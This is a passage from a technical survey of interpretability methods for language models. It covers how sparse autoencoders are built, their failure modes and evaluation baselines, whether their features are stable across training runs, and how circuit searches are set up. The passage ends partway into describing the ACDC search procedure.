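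### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a practical substitute for that larger network. For an activation $a$ with $d$ numbers, it has a layer with far more than $d$ units, and training pushes most of those units to zero on any given input.

1. The encoder computes a strength for every dictionary element, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$. If the dictionary is $e$ times as large as the activation, $z$ has $e \times d$ entries. For GPT-2 small's residual stream and $e = 8$, that makes 6,144.
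2. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its strength, to get a reconstruction $\hat a = Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder over a large body of text to minimise

$$\|a - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Counting the active elements would penalize density more directly, but the count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it would provide no gradient for training. The dictionary vectors normally must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double every vector and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active elements.

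The penalty can give the wrong answer even in two dimensions. With dictionary vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the SAE can reconstruct the activation $(1, 1)$ from the first two vectors at strength 1 each, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or from the diagonal vector alone at strength $\sqrt 2$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the one using the diagonal vector has the lower loss.

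Suppose that the first coordinate stands for "French" and the second for "verb", and that later layers use them separately. The SAE will still learn a single "French verb" feature, just as it would if later layers responded to French verbs as a unit. Reconstruction is the same in both cases because both sums give the network the same activation. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to change the first coordinate alone and check whether later layers respond as though only the language had changed. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that SAE training alone supports a claim about one sparse way to write the activations, not about a unique set of concepts.

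The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total loss for the diagonal vector is lowest at a strength of 1.31 instead of 1.41, because this decrease reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Most newer designs avoid this shrinkage by using another method to choose which elements stay active.

| Design | Elements that stay active | What the researcher sets |
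|---|---|---|
| Standard | those with a strength above zero under the penalty | $\lambda$ |
| Top-$k$ | the $k$ strongest for each activation | $k$, commonly 32 to 150 |
| Batch Top-$k$ | the strongest across a batch, with an average of $k$ per activation | average $k$ |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold that training finds for each element | $\lambda$ and settings for learning the thresholds |

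These designs don't remove the ambiguity. In the example, a Top-$k$ SAE with $k = 1$ can reconstruct $(1, 1)$ exactly only with the diagonal vector. With $k = 2$, both descriptions fit, but the diagonal one uses only one of the two allowed active latents, which leaves the other free to represent something else.

The researcher must also choose the dictionary's size. Barez and colleagues report values of $e$ from 2 to 16, depending on the layer, and warn that 10–50% of the elements in a poorly tuned SAE may rarely or never activate. Anthropic thought its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 34 million elements, was still orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Ronge and colleagues observe that nobody has said exactly what a complete set would be. The loss does not provide a natural stopping point either. A large enough dictionary could have one element for every activation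 in the training data, which would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active element but explain nothing.

After training, another language model usually labels each dictionary element based on the texts that activate it most. The label doesn't describe the element's effect on the output. If "feature" just means "dictionary element", the only possible mistakes are technical ones, such as poor reconstruction, dead elements and duplicates. Determining whether the elements belong to the network requires separate tests, with quality scores and random baselines.

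### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one feature often becomes several, which is called feature splitting. Splitting can help. For example, an element that responds to "bank" in every sense may become one for investment banks and another for river banks. But splitting can also replace general features with many specific ones. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A large SAE could learn nine elements, one for each combination, instead of these six. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the L1 sparsity penalty for a red circle is 2 with separate "red" and "circle" elements but 1.41 with a single "red circle" element. With ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionary would need 100 elements to replace 20.

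Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe an example from David Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem. An SAE may have an element that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short", while a separate element for "short" does.

The toy dictionary shows why training favors this. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for everything else specific to "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is $(1, 1)$, and the SAE can replace $(0, 1)$ with the diagonal vector without losing reconstruction accuracy. The element for "short" now includes the S direction, and the penalty on that word falls from 2 to 1.41. The general "starts with S" element still works as before on "snake".

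To detect absorption, researchers train a probe for the same concept as the SAE feature. They look for words on which the probe responds strongly but the feature doesn't, while another active element points partly along the probe's direction. In the toy case, the cosine similarity between the "short" element and the S direction is 0.71.

Whether absorption is an error depends on how we define a feature. If a feature is a recognisable property, such as "starts with S", the SAE feature is a detector that misses some cases, which would be dangerous if the property were "asks for help with a weapon". If a feature is a direction, the network's representation is intact and only the SAE fails to capture it. If a feature is a dictionary element, there is no error, because the SAE found a sparser sum. Absorption is a good reason to use a probe when the concept is known in advance and keep SAEs for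 exploration, roughly as Barez and colleagues recommend.

### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't seem to fit on a line. Sunday is next to Monday, but a model that placed the days from Monday to Sunday along one direction would put them at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They had to rule out pairs of one-dimensional features that merely occur in the same place.

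They call a feature $f$ reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into parts $a$ and $b$ that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be roughly independent, and dog breeds would exclude one another. Anything that resists both separations is irreducible. Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

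$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

$S$ is the information the parts share under the rotation that best separates them. For points on a circle, $S$ stays above zero because knowing the horizontal position always narrows down the vertical one. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest fraction of points that fit in a thin band around a line, and it is high when one part is often inactive. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

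To find candidates, they grouped SAE elements that point in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored each resulting cloud of points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years 15th, and the one for months 28th. The points in each of these groups formed a circle in calendar order.

Next they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In both models, they moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would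 give, so it apparently can't do the arithmetic.

Even models that can do the arithmetic may not do it on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, but it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the machinery it uses for ordinary base-10 addition, and then converts 14 to February. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because moving the activation from August to May on the circle changes which month goes into the sum, and that would change the answer whether the model then adds on the circle or in base 10.

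Other researchers have extended the idea from circles to manifolds, smooth curved surfaces with few dimensions. They usually vary a concept such as temperature or year in a fixed sentence, find the few directions along which the activations vary most, and fit a curve or surface to the points. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how an SAE represents such a surface. Ideally a small, fixed group of elements would span it, but the sparsity penalty favors elements that each point at a particular part of the surface. For a day at 51° on a circle of radius 1, a horizontal and a vertical element need strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, a total of about 1.41, whereas an element pointing straight at that day needs a strength of only 1.

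In five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two solutions, with many overlapping elements that each covered part of the surface. For calendar years, some elements responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Someone reading the elements one by one would see a list of unrelated detectors, and steering with one of them would push the activation off the surface. Bhalla and colleagues also question the grouping step that Engels and colleagues used. For colours, days and temperature, grouping elements that activate together matched the known concepts, while grouping elements with similar directions did not. The comparison covered only three elements per concept, so it is suggestive at best.

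A curve fitted to activations can misdescribe the feature. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very late on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Tuesday on the circle of weekdays, as if the circle recorded time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day and had the model complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a time-of-day direction that lies off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

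Nothing else the researchers tried filled the gaps between the days either. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words. So the model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days of the week are an easy case because there are only seven, and colours or temperatures may turn out differently. But anyone who fits a curve through a few averages should check that real inputs produce activations between them.

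### Primitives of the algorithm

A more ambitious definition underlies many of these disputes. It treats features as the basic variables and operations of the algorithm that the network carries out, so it is a mistake to count something as a feature if it tracks the input but plays no part in the algorithm. Extracting features then means reverse engineering the computation, sometimes from the weights instead of the activations, and this is difficult even for tiny networks. Researchers studying a small network that does modular addition checked every possible input and concluded that the MLP multiplies sines and cosines, but they did not know how. They later worked out that it does this by approximating an integral.

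The definition also assumes that there is a single correct algorithm, which is often doubtful. The model of coloured shapes can be described with two variables, with nine cases, or with a list of every image and its answer, and all three can match its behaviour on the images tested. The two-variable description is the most compact and, if it is right, predicts what happens with a new combination. The nine cases let someone testing the model check each case instead of each image, much as software testers divide inputs into classes that they expect to behave alike. A list suits knowledge such as celebrities' birthdays, which probably has no structure beyond memorised facts. Most features extracted from large models are probably closer to cases than to primitives, which is harmless as long as nobody assumes that the network itself will generalise according to those features.

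Smith thinks the "strong feature hypothesis", which would make such caution unnecessary, is probably false for several reasons. Under this hypothesis, the strong linear hypothesis holds and every direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation, so a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. A safety team could then check each entry in the catalogue.

Some variables mean nothing outside the program they belong to. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but you couldn't understand the counter from the program's inputs and outputs alone. A feature's meaning can also depend on the circuit it belongs to. In small Pythia models, Smith found SAE features that, in one kind of sentence, seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated these features most strongly pointed to something narrower.

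The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without containing any explicit statement of it. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, without recording anywhere why that move is better. Goals could be implicit too. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to reproduce, but nothing in them represents that aim. So although a catalogue of features could reveal that a model represents deception, the lack of such an entry would not show that the model won't deceive.

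Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind at the time, accepts that the weak hypothesis is well supported and that SAEs are worth pursuing. The strong hypothesis seems to predict that wide, well-tuned dictionaries will converge on one set of features, but in the discussion under the essay Smith knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds can learn substantially different features. Bhalla and colleagues explain this by arguing that many different sets of elements can cover the same curved surface equally well. If they are right, the surface may stay the same when the dictionary changes, but the individual directions are then not the units that the strong hypothesis needs.

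## Testing whether extracted features belong to the network

An SAE produces a full dictionary from any set of activations, even random noise. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to describe the activations sparsely, but most researchers want to claim more, for example that GPT-2 small represents "text in French" and that a particular dictionary element captures this. They have no list of the model's real features to check against, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as scores for the dictionary, comparisons with cases where there is little to find, and repeated training runs.

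### What the usual scores measure

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the overall spread of the activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstructions score 1, and giving the average every time scores 0. Another common score, loss recovered, depends on how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction takes the activation's place. Suppose the model's average prediction loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with reconstructions and to 11.0 with zeros. The SAE then recovers $(11.0-3.2)/(11.0-3.0) = 97.5\%$ of the loss. Both scores apply to the dictionary as a whole, so they are not evidence about what any one element means.

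Automated interpretability scoring, or AutoInterp, tests the labels of individual elements. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. A language model reads up to 15 texts on which an element is most active and writes a short description. Another copy of the model gets the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the element at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. It predicts which texts activate the element, and the score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

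Labelling an element by its top examples can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, cite a 2021 criticism of the practice by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. For example, an element might respond strongly to 100 French legal texts and weakly to 9,900 other French texts. Its top 15 examples would all be legal texts, so it would be labelled "French legal text", which fits only 1% of the texts that activate it. Testing the label on weaker activations exposes this mistake. The opposite mistake, labelling an element "French" when it responds only to French legal texts, is harder to catch. The predictor will still get almost everything right, because hardly any of the 50 random texts are in French. Testing the label on near misses, such as French recipes, would expose the mistake.

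Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as a review's sentiment or the language of a text. The tester picks the element whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on that element alone. High accuracy shows that one element is enough to detect the concept but, as with other probes, doesn't show that the model uses that element. Choosing the best of tens of thousands of elements also makes chance correlations likely.

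RAVEL tests whether editing SAE features can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. The tester takes the model's activation at the word "Paris" and replaces some of its SAE feature strengths with those from "Tokyo", using training to choose which ones. After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it always preserves the other attributes but never changes the target.

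*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines these tests with a test for feature absorption and several more interventions. One of the interventions tests whether removing a few elements makes the model forget a subject without harming its other knowledge. The suite has become the standard benchmark for SAEs, but a good result on it is only as informative as the individual scores.

### Recovering known features

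Artificial activations get round the lack of a list, because their features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each had 3,200 elements and a target of 20 active ones, so the researchers had given it the right answer to both of the questions that are hardest to settle in practice. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest dictionary vector.

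When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary vector. When the frequencies varied, as they seem to in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

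The recovered features were nearly all among the most common, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the dictionary. Feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations to about 3 in a million. The most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can approximate the remaining features by combining other vectors, since 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions leave few directions uncovered. So TopK's 43% is better than it sounds for representing typical activations, but not for finding a rare feature, such as one for requests about nerve agents.

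Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 active elements per activation, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions than the looser limits of the other designs. This explanation is a conjecture, but TopK's near-perfect score with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the task the other designs failed at was possible.

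TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where its average similarity to the true directions was 0.64, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the others. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artefact of synthetic data, because TopK SAEs trained on a real model did not clearly beat partly random ones. That inference is weak, because the same experiments suggest that the usual scores do not show whether an SAE has recovered features. If so, they also cannot show that TopK lost its advantage.

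### Freezing part of the SAE

For those experiments, Korznikov and colleagues prevented training from changing part of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
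- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine each element's strength stay random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 elements, about 160 of them active at a time, trained on a middle layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
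|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one element | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five elements | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Comparing the best baseline on each measure with the trained SAEs, the scores are 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing but trailed by 0.06 at probing, while the frozen decoder roughly matched it at probing but trailed at editing. Across layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore fair to say that the baselines nearly match the trained SAEs, but the word "match" in the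 paper's abstract is too strong.

The experiment shows that good scores don't imply learned features, because an SAE can score almost as well with many of its parameters held near random values. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and even the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. Let $r$ be a dictionary vector's starting value and $f$ a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector $0.8r + 0.6f$ also has length 1, satisfies the soft-frozen constraint, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictest version tested required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting value, which still permits 0.31 with the feature. It scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

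AutoInterp and sparse probing depend only on the elements' strengths, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore still learn what these two scores measure. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test, and it shows the advantage of training more clearly. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's elements scored above 0.7 on AutoInterp, and its probing accuracy was 0.64 instead of 0.72.

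The RAVEL results also need care, because trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, barely more than an edit that does nothing. One frozen decoder on Llama had an explained variance of 0 and did no better than guessing on probing, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. A small gap between scores this close to the floor is weak evidence of whether an SAE has learned features.

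Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. If a new SAE design beat their baselines by a wide margin, that would be better evidence for the design than any of the scores alone.

### SAEs for random networks

These experiments all used activations from trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of token embeddings, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

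The control scored near chance on AutoInterp. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones, and in the largest model the results for random and trained networks overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that AutoInterp can distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones.

Random layers preserve structure in their input, as the probes on untrained BERT suggested. If the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, a sparse sum of the same features in new directions. An SAE can then find an element for the word "Paris", and a language model will label it correctly. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers make their input sparser, and they leave open whether this matters more than the preserved structure.

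They detected the difference between the networks by measuring how many distinct tokens activate each element. If a share $\pi(v)$ of the element's total activation falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v).$$

An element that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because an element that responded equally to eight unrelated words would also have an entropy of 2.08. But it revealed a difference between trained and random models that AutoInterp did not, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random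 ones.

### Different seeds, sizes and data

If a dictionary element belongs to the network, training another SAE on the same activations should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. They paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45°.

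Two SAEs with 32,768 elements, trained on Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had excellent labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the matching algorithm could only pair it with a feature for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses features that look interpretable, and a good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE.

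Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. The older ReLU design was more stable than TopK. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that dictionary size also changes which features appear, and that a second SAE can break an SAE's features down into more specific ones. They concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single set of features that would suit every analysis.

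The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Small amounts were often enough to do well on the usual scores. One ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million activations, compared with 99.5% for its reference. The features needed much more data to stabilize. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

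Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, which counts a feature as matched if its encoder and decoder vectors both lead to the same partner, however dissimilar the two features are. By this measure, 67% of features already matched at 5 million activations. However, in two of the three published examples, the partners have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from that shared start, and the figures don't measure how well features would match across different seeds.

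### Subspaces that recur

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with different initial weights but the same data. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a dictionary vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. If that number is $X_i$, the estimated probability that the feature reappears is

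$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion activations.

Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed because they activate rarely. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the labels of stable features. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which AutoInterp scores would not have done reliably.

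Unstable features from different runs also lay in similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. They placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. The SAEs found those 80 in almost every run, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run learned its own set of vectors for the plane because many sets cover it about equally well. Bhalla and colleagues made a similar argument for curved surfaces.

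The evidence is less clear in GPT-2 than in the plane. The unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism behind unstable features, not as an explanation of all of them.

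### The case for SAEs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) treat instability as a problem to solve rather than a reason to abandon SAEs. They argue that the field should routinely measure consistency and design for it. Their score pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on a language model's activations. Many features could fail to reappear even with this score. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

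To improve consistency, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

Features that appear consistently across runs can still be wrong, since every run could make the same mistake, such as merging "French" and "verb". In the GPT-2 experiments, the ReLU design had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance than TopK. TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable on GPT-2, although in the synthetic test one recovered nearly all the equally common features and the other almost none. Either the synthetic test is a poor model of real activations, or measuring stability does not detect a large difference in how well SAEs recover features.

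Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more ambitious defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is exactly a sparse sum of "atomic" features, with at most $K$ active at once, and that all combinations of $K$ features occur in enough variety. They prove that, under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ elements. Their intuition is that someone with a single word for "tree beside a pavement" needs an extra word to describe a tree on its own, so a compact vocabulary tends to keep "tree" and "pavement" separate.

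Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom. The theory predicts that these SAEs will find the most common atoms first, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 elements had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 elements. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15%.

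They also found that feature splitting can reverse. As the dictionary grew, a feature for words starting with "a" split into more specific features, then returned alongside them. This temporary split disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active elements as the largest, so an overly strict limit on active elements may have caused it.

These results weaken the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, and they fit the synthetic experiment, in which SAEs also found the common features first. But Peng and colleagues studied finished text embeddings, not the internal layers of a model that generates text, and they didn't test the effect of changing only the seed. Persistence across sizes also doesn't prove that a feature is atomic, since a feature that merges two properties could persist if those properties usually occur together.

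Makelov and colleagues avoid the question of whether an SAE has found the one true set of features. They compare it with features computed from known properties of the task. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, their feature for "the right answer is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the average activation on sentences with that answer minus the average on all sentences. They do the same for the repeated name and for the order of the names. An SAE does well if its features let an experimenter edit these properties about as precisely as the computed ones do, even if its directions are different. Some recent designs passed this test when trained on sentences from the task. The drawback is that someone has to work out the relevant properties first, and here they came from years of attention to one small task.

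### Checks for a feature claim

Barez and colleagues recommend several checks for SAE features, and the experiments on random networks, frozen parts and repeated runs suggest others. For the claim that a dictionary element represents "text in French" in GPT-2 small, they come to this:

1. Test the label on new texts that activate the element at every strength, and on near misses such as Spanish.
2. Run the same procedure on a GPT-2 small with random weights. If an equally good "French" element turns up, training the network wasn't necessary to produce it.
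3. If a benchmark score is part of the argument, train the three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap for each score separately, over several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE.
4. Train more SAEs with different seeds and report how often the element reappears, along with the dictionary's share of dead and duplicate elements. If it rarely reappears but its subspace does, make the claim about the subspace.
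5. Remove the element and see whether the model loses the ability to write French. If it doesn't, other features may carry the same information.
6. Activate the element on English text and see whether the model switches to French. If it doesn't, the element is not enough on its own to represent the concept.
7. Check that these interventions change the language and little else. If the model also becomes more formal, the element contains more than French.
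8. Compare the element with a simple probe or a difference of averages for French. If those detect and change the language better, the SAE hasn't isolated the concept well.
9. Describe the dictionary as one workable decomposition of the activations, not the only one.

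## Finding a circuit and scoring it

A feature that passes all these checks still explains only part of a computation. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network that produces the behaviour on its own. For example, they might look for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, divide the network into parts, and remove parts as long as the behaviour remains. Each of these choices can change the circuit they find.

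### Choices before the search

In practice, researchers define a behaviour by a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt also has a partner, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, which supplies replacement values for the parts of the network that the experimenter removes. Most searches look for one circuit that covers the whole set, though some newer methods find a circuit for a single prompt.

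The metric turns the output into a number. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit can get a perfect score even if it makes "the" more probable than either. An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_y p_M(y) \ln \frac{p_M(y)}{p_C(y)},$$

which is 0 when the circuit $C$ gives every possible next token $y$ the same probability as the full model $M$. Under this metric, a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

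The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, but they can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a neuron or an SAE feature. Some researchers also treat the same head at different token positions as separate nodes, because a head may matter only at the final token "to".

A circuit that specifies edges makes a stronger claim than one that lists only nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Many evaluations ignore this difference and keep all the outgoing connections of every node in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that doing so raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search had selected.

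The last choice is what to put in place of the ablated parts. Experimenters can use zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt, which is called resample ablation. Like averages, resampled activations preserve whatever stays the same across the reference prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that this choice can determine whether an edge belongs to the circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". From one edge, the network uses only the position of each token, which doesn't depend on the text. Resample ablation makes this edge look irrelevant because it replaces the position signal with an identical one. The edge looks essential under zero ablation, which deletes the signal and breaks the program.

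The two ablations define different tasks, so neither result is wrong. In the John and Mary example, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes it as given that the model will output a name and wants to know how it picks the right one.

### Search methods

Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen receivers and leaves its other connections unchanged. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

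In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this kind of search with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
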